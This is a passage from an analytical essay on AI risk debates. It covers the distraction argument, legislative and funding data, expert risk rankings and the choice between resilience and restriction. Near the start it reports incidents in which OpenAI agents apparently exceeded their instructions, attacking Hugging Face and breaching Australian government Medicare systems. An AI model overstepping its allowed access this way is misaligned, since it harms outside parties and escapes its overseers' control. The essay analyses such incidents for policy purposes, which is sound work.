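| Does the damage come in one event or build up? | One attack over three days | One breach, though OpenAI's agents also accessed other government sites |
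| Can anyone observe it now? | Yes, and the victim disclosed it | Yes, but only because OpenAI searched old records |

Both cases involved existing models, and neither needed superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. But some capability was necessary. The drafting tool in Nevada, which can get a ruling wrong, cannot go looking for another government's files. A pause in AI progress would therefore leave this risk in place, while further progress could increase it.

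The question about aims does not sort these cases well. The Medicare agent pursued an aim that people had given it, and OpenAI would have been happy with a good answer about medical spending, but the agent used means that nobody had approved. It is more precise to ask whether the AI took significant steps outside its instructions. It did in both cases, but not in Robodebt, where the computer did exactly what its rules required.

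The two cases also differ in how easy the harm was to observe. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, while the Australian government learned of the breach affecting it from the company that caused it. If incidents come to light mainly because developers search their own records, the agents of developers that don't search will appear safer than those of developers that do.

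### Why the causes combine

Each breach requires both an agent that exceeds its instructions and organisations that fail to stop it, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete two billion runs and that one run in ten million includes an attempt to enter an outside system without permission. That makes 200 attempts. If the developer's safeguards and the target's defences together fail to stop half of these, 100 succeed. Halving the number of attempts would prevent 50 breaches, and so would halving their combined failure rate.

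The calculation treats the two causes as independent, but a more capable agent may defeat the same defences more often. If nine in ten of the same 200 attempts succeed, there are 180 breaches, even though no organisation has become more careless. Capability is rising. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated attack (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, 2026). Faster AI research could also leave developers less time to study each model's behaviour. At some level of ability, an organisation might do everything anyone could reasonably expect and still fail, and "institutional failure" would then be a poor description.

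The 2026 incidents had not reached that point, if Kwon's description of the Medicare breach is fair. Ordinary precautions might have prevented the breach, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for stronger defences. But the incidents count against their claim that the risks arise when people deploy AI. OpenAI was still training or evaluating the models, and it had never offered the one in the Medicare case to the public.

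In these cases, agents went beyond their instructions and weak institutions let them, so the accidents can't be classed strictly as either social risk or loss of control. The division still works for other cases. Robodebt belongs under social risk because its formula never exceeded its instructions, while a sufficiently powerful system that might escape even from a careful company belongs under loss of control.

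### What the incidents do to the charge of panic

The agents took harmful steps that nobody had requested. They did not turn on people in the sense Andreessen meant when he said AI could no more do that than a toaster could, but unlike a toaster, they could act harmfully without being told to. Anyone who calls every fear of uncontrolled AI a moral panic now has to explain why these incidents are not evidence for that fear.

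The sceptics' claim about proportion is better supported. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor, though he thought the issue serious. A newspaper that presented the Medicare breach as the start of a machine takeover would be exaggerating. Public concern was also high before Australians heard about the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a survey from August in which 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The Medicare breach cannot explain those answers, although the attack on Hugging Face was already public.

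How much the incidents should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how likely they were if no catastrophe is coming. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, and thinks such incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if a catastrophe is coming. If they also think the incidents had a 60 per cent chance of happening if agents are faulty but manageable, their estimate should rise only to about 3 per cent. If they had put that second chance at 10 per cent, their estimate should rise to about 16 per cent. The incidents should therefore most worry the people who were surest that agents would stay within their instructions.

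## Whether the three views compete for attention and need different policies

People's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe influence what governments do. Some critics argue that warnings about extinction have already drawn too much attention, money and legislation away from the harm that AI does now. If so, people who fear an intelligence explosion and people who study the harm AI does in benefits offices compete with each other, even if both dangers are real.

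### The distraction argument

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained how the distraction might work in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, their 2023 essay judging extinction by AI very unlikely. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a society can fix on one subject. If extinction became a global priority, work on surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers would get less time and money.

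They compared the case for making it a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of hell, which would be infinitely bad, is too great a risk. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs any finite loss. But people do not treat asteroids this way. A large one could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on deflection because an impact is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

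Richards and colleagues did not want research on existential risk to stop. They also conceded that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, which suggests that the amount of attention AI gets is not fixed. Suppose a legislature has time for 20 bills a year, and four are about ordinary harms from AI, such as biased hiring. Warnings about extinction then lead to two more, on the most capable models. If AI still gets only four bills, two of the earlier ones drop out. If the warnings make AI more prominent and it gets seven bills, five can address ordinary harms, one more than before.

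Other replies question whether the warnings caused the distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, asks why society should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

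### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants in two experiments were all American, and in the other half were American and half British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, that warned of catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in content more than in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

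The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four tests would pass the threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The third and largest experiment found no such difference.

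The article's title goes beyond this evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments also provide little evidence about budgets or laws. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a government has to divide limited money between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of coverage, and a few officials and donors could change their priorities even if public opinion stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

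People who want the public to act on AI may even do better to talk about immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raised concern. If they are right, someone who fears an intelligence explosion has a practical reason to talk about jobs too.

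### Laws and money

American state legislatures provide more direct evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, sorted the states' AI bills by subject in *The State of State AI 2025*. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6 per cent of the bills, high-risk or automated decisions for 11.7 per cent, employment for 9.6 per cent and health for 8.8 per cent. Frontier and foundation models (large general-purpose systems) accounted for 2.9 per cent, and "AI safety" for another 5.4 per cent. Even if every bill in those last two groups was about catastrophe, they would make up only one bill in 12.

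Laws that passed show a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) lists 26 American laws, two of which, in California and New York, concern frontier models. By July 2026, more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Chatbots drew the most legislative activity, with nearly 100 bills in 34 states and at least a dozen new laws (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*). IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes separate bills for health care, employment and pricing algorithms.

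We can't tell from these counts what legislatures would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and one hard-fought bill on frontier models may take more time than several on chatbots. But if fear of extinction had dominated the agenda, far more of the bills should be about it. Brennen also notes that the Trump administration and federal lawmakers were trying to stop or limit new state AI laws, which threatens rules on ordinary harms more directly than concern about extinction does.

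The critics' complaint fits international meetings better. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth was about AI's effects on society. The British government said that existing international and national bodies could deal with other harms. Yet a few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most capable models. The distraction argument also has influence. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords report said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

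Competition for money is harder to trace. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety. It calls efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI "profoundly underfunded", though it said so in an appeal to other donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 184 grants in 2025 from Coefficient's fund for this work. But AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient supports, so if it cut those grants, the money might go to global health rather than to researchers studying biased algorithms.

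Some funders of work on AI's present harms increased their support while the risk of human extinction from AI was in the news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Funders might have given even more without the talk of extinction, but there is no obvious sign that they cut back.

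### How 272 experts ranked the risks

If attention and money are limited, a ranking of the risks should help to allocate them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

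For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first for a business-as-usual scenario, in which companies and governments take no additional measures against the risks of AI, and then for one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

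| | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition to develop AI fastest | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

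The averages in this table are almost equal, so their order means little. But the list includes dangers from both sides of the distraction debate. With practical measures, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also stayed above 10 per cent.

The percentages look alarming partly because the study defined a catastrophe broadly, as either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher threshold for deaths (800 million in one) produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030.

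The panel probably leans towards concern as well. Saeri and colleagues know of 826 people who received an invitation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The description of the practical measures was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI, as with the referee who stops checking drafts, ranked eighth among these concerns but only 20th for severity.

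A ranking by severity is not enough to set a budget, because the study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. A government may do more good by spending on a moderate risk it can halve than on a severe one it cannot reduce.

The experts agreed more about who should act. They judged users and the public to be the most exposed, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough, because a developer that slows down for safety puts only itself at a disadvantage while everyone benefits.

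### Why commentators disagree

Evidence can help settle the dispute if people disagree about what will happen, but much less if they disagree about what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and classed each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identified the premises at the root of each disagreement.

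On existential risk, 40 per cent of these root disagreements were about causal claims, 26 per cent about forecasts and only 11 per cent about values. On jobs, 48 per cent were about forecasts, 38 per cent about causal claims and 7 per cent about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

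Values played a larger part in some arguments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for the people it harms. Guests debating AI companions also disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship.

If Koçak and colleagues are right, much of the quarrel about distraction is a disagreement about probabilities. Two people who both put the chance of an AI takeover at one in ten would be unlikely to argue over whether it deserved discussion. But one host chose all the guests in the study, and people who have lost their benefits because of a computer rarely appear on such programmes. In 76 per cent of cases, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Human coders checked the results for only 30 speakers.

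Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful that evidence will bring the two sides together. They expect the differences in worldview to last, so they look for policies that can work without agreement. But METR's assessment of Anthropic changed some researchers' minds, which suggests that evidence can still persuade people.

### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a compromise between the two camps will not always work, because defences against one danger can make the other worse. They recommend resilience, which means preparing so that a shock does less damage. Examples include research on how criminals actually use AI, mandatory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers, stronger safety nets and support for a free press, all of which would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

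Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. This includes licences, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits would eventually fail, because the knowledge is already widespread and building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. They also expect the limits to leave everyone dependent on a few companies in the meantime. They compare this to the situation in the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

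They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They distrust estimates of AI risk, which often differ by orders of magnitude, as those from the Delphi panel and the tournaments do. The principle is attractive, but applied strictly it would have ruled out restricting leaded petrol in 1925, when reasonable people could still reject Henderson's warning.

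People who fear an intelligence explosion want someone to be able to slow AI development itself, because they doubt that defences in the rest of society could keep up. Training the most capable models still requires large data centres, so governments could make developers report their biggest training runs, admit inspectors and stop at agreed limits. Cheaper copies of these models would appear later, but the delay might give others time to prepare.

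Controls on chip sales would not be enough. Progress can accelerate in Davidson and Houlden's model even though computing power stays fixed, so an explosion could happen on machines that companies already own. Governments would have to monitor how companies use their computers as well as how many they buy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two approaches conflict. Suppose every organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting criminals steal it. If two organisations hold such models, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 2 per cent. If 100 hold them, it is about 63 per cent. Suppose also that 1,000 hospitals are split evenly among these models. With two models, a flaw in one exposes 500 hospitals, whereas with 100 models it exposes ten. Restricting who can hold the models therefore makes theft less likely but a shared failure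 much larger. It also gives two companies, and whoever licenses them, power over everyone who needs their models.

Another disadvantage of open release is that nobody can recall the copies, whereas a government that restricts a model too cautiously can lift the restriction later. That can also be hard, because companies that profit from a licence will lobby to keep it. Richards and colleagues add that limits on open release could hinder rules to prevent monopolies or make AI more transparent.

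Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, but acknowledge that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would do little about models that people have already downloaded, so the policy depends on noticing danger before a release.

People who regard the fear as a moral panic mostly object to restriction. Andreessen's complaint that licences shut out small companies resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration, but Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend many things governments should do.

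Many measures do not force a choice between the two dangers:

| | Effect on the risk of an intelligence explosion | Effect on harm in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to train the most capable models | Could slow it, if governments can enforce them | Little direct benefit, and more dependence on a few suppliers |
| Open release of capable models | Spreads abilities that nobody can take back | More competition and outside scrutiny |
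| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Earlier warning | Earlier correction of errors |
| A duty to prove a debt before collecting it | Almost none | Would have stopped most of Robodebt |

### What the two camps recommend together

Besides their forecasts, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on a good deal of policy in the joint statement that Asterisk published. Both sides recommend the following:

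- Researchers should keep working on alignment, the problem of making AI act on people's values, but nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence. People should treat every system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- The law should require developers of the most capable models to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection.
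- Governments should employ enough experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Information about capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, without wanting to force it into everything.

Despite this agreement, Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the *AI 2027* team about alignment. They expect controls other than alignment to manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

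The statement does not settle whether governments should license models, pause their development or allow open release, the questions on which the camps differ most. It also offers little to someone who has lost an unemployment appeal. A ban on autonomous decisions would not affect Nevada's tool, because a referee signs every ruling. The independent audits would check the model's safety but not how long the referee spent reading.

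### How official texts divide the risks

The European Union's AI Act has two main sets of rules, one for high-risk uses of AI and one for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits and helping judges to apply the law. Suppliers of systems for these uses must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the models are used for. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has especially powerful capabilities, and its developer must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

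The code of practice that developers can follow to comply with these rules names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights and society as a whole, but the code leaves them more discretion over these.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries under Yoshua Bengio, uses the word "systemic" differently. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, and its systemic risks are effects on labour markets and on human autonomy. A minister who promises to tackle systemic risk could therefore mean either preventing an AI takeover or helping young people find work.

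Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields as high-risk, because a benefits office may use AI both to decide claims and to turn scanned letters into text. The Act partly avoids this by exempting systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence the decision. But a tool like Nevada's is hard to classify under this exemption, because its influence may be small when the referee studies the evidence and rewrites the draft, and a hurried referee may let it decide the case.

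The Act might not cover Robodebt, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Other harms are covered by neither the rules for models nor the rules for uses. A chatbot that helps people write appeals is not a high-risk system merely because thousands of them use it and overwhelm the tribunal. Nor is a coding assistant high-risk merely because firms that use it stop hiring beginners.

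Correlated error is hard to catch even in hiring, which the Act classes as high-risk. Employers that share a model may each use it lawfully, and the company that built it may never see whom they reject.
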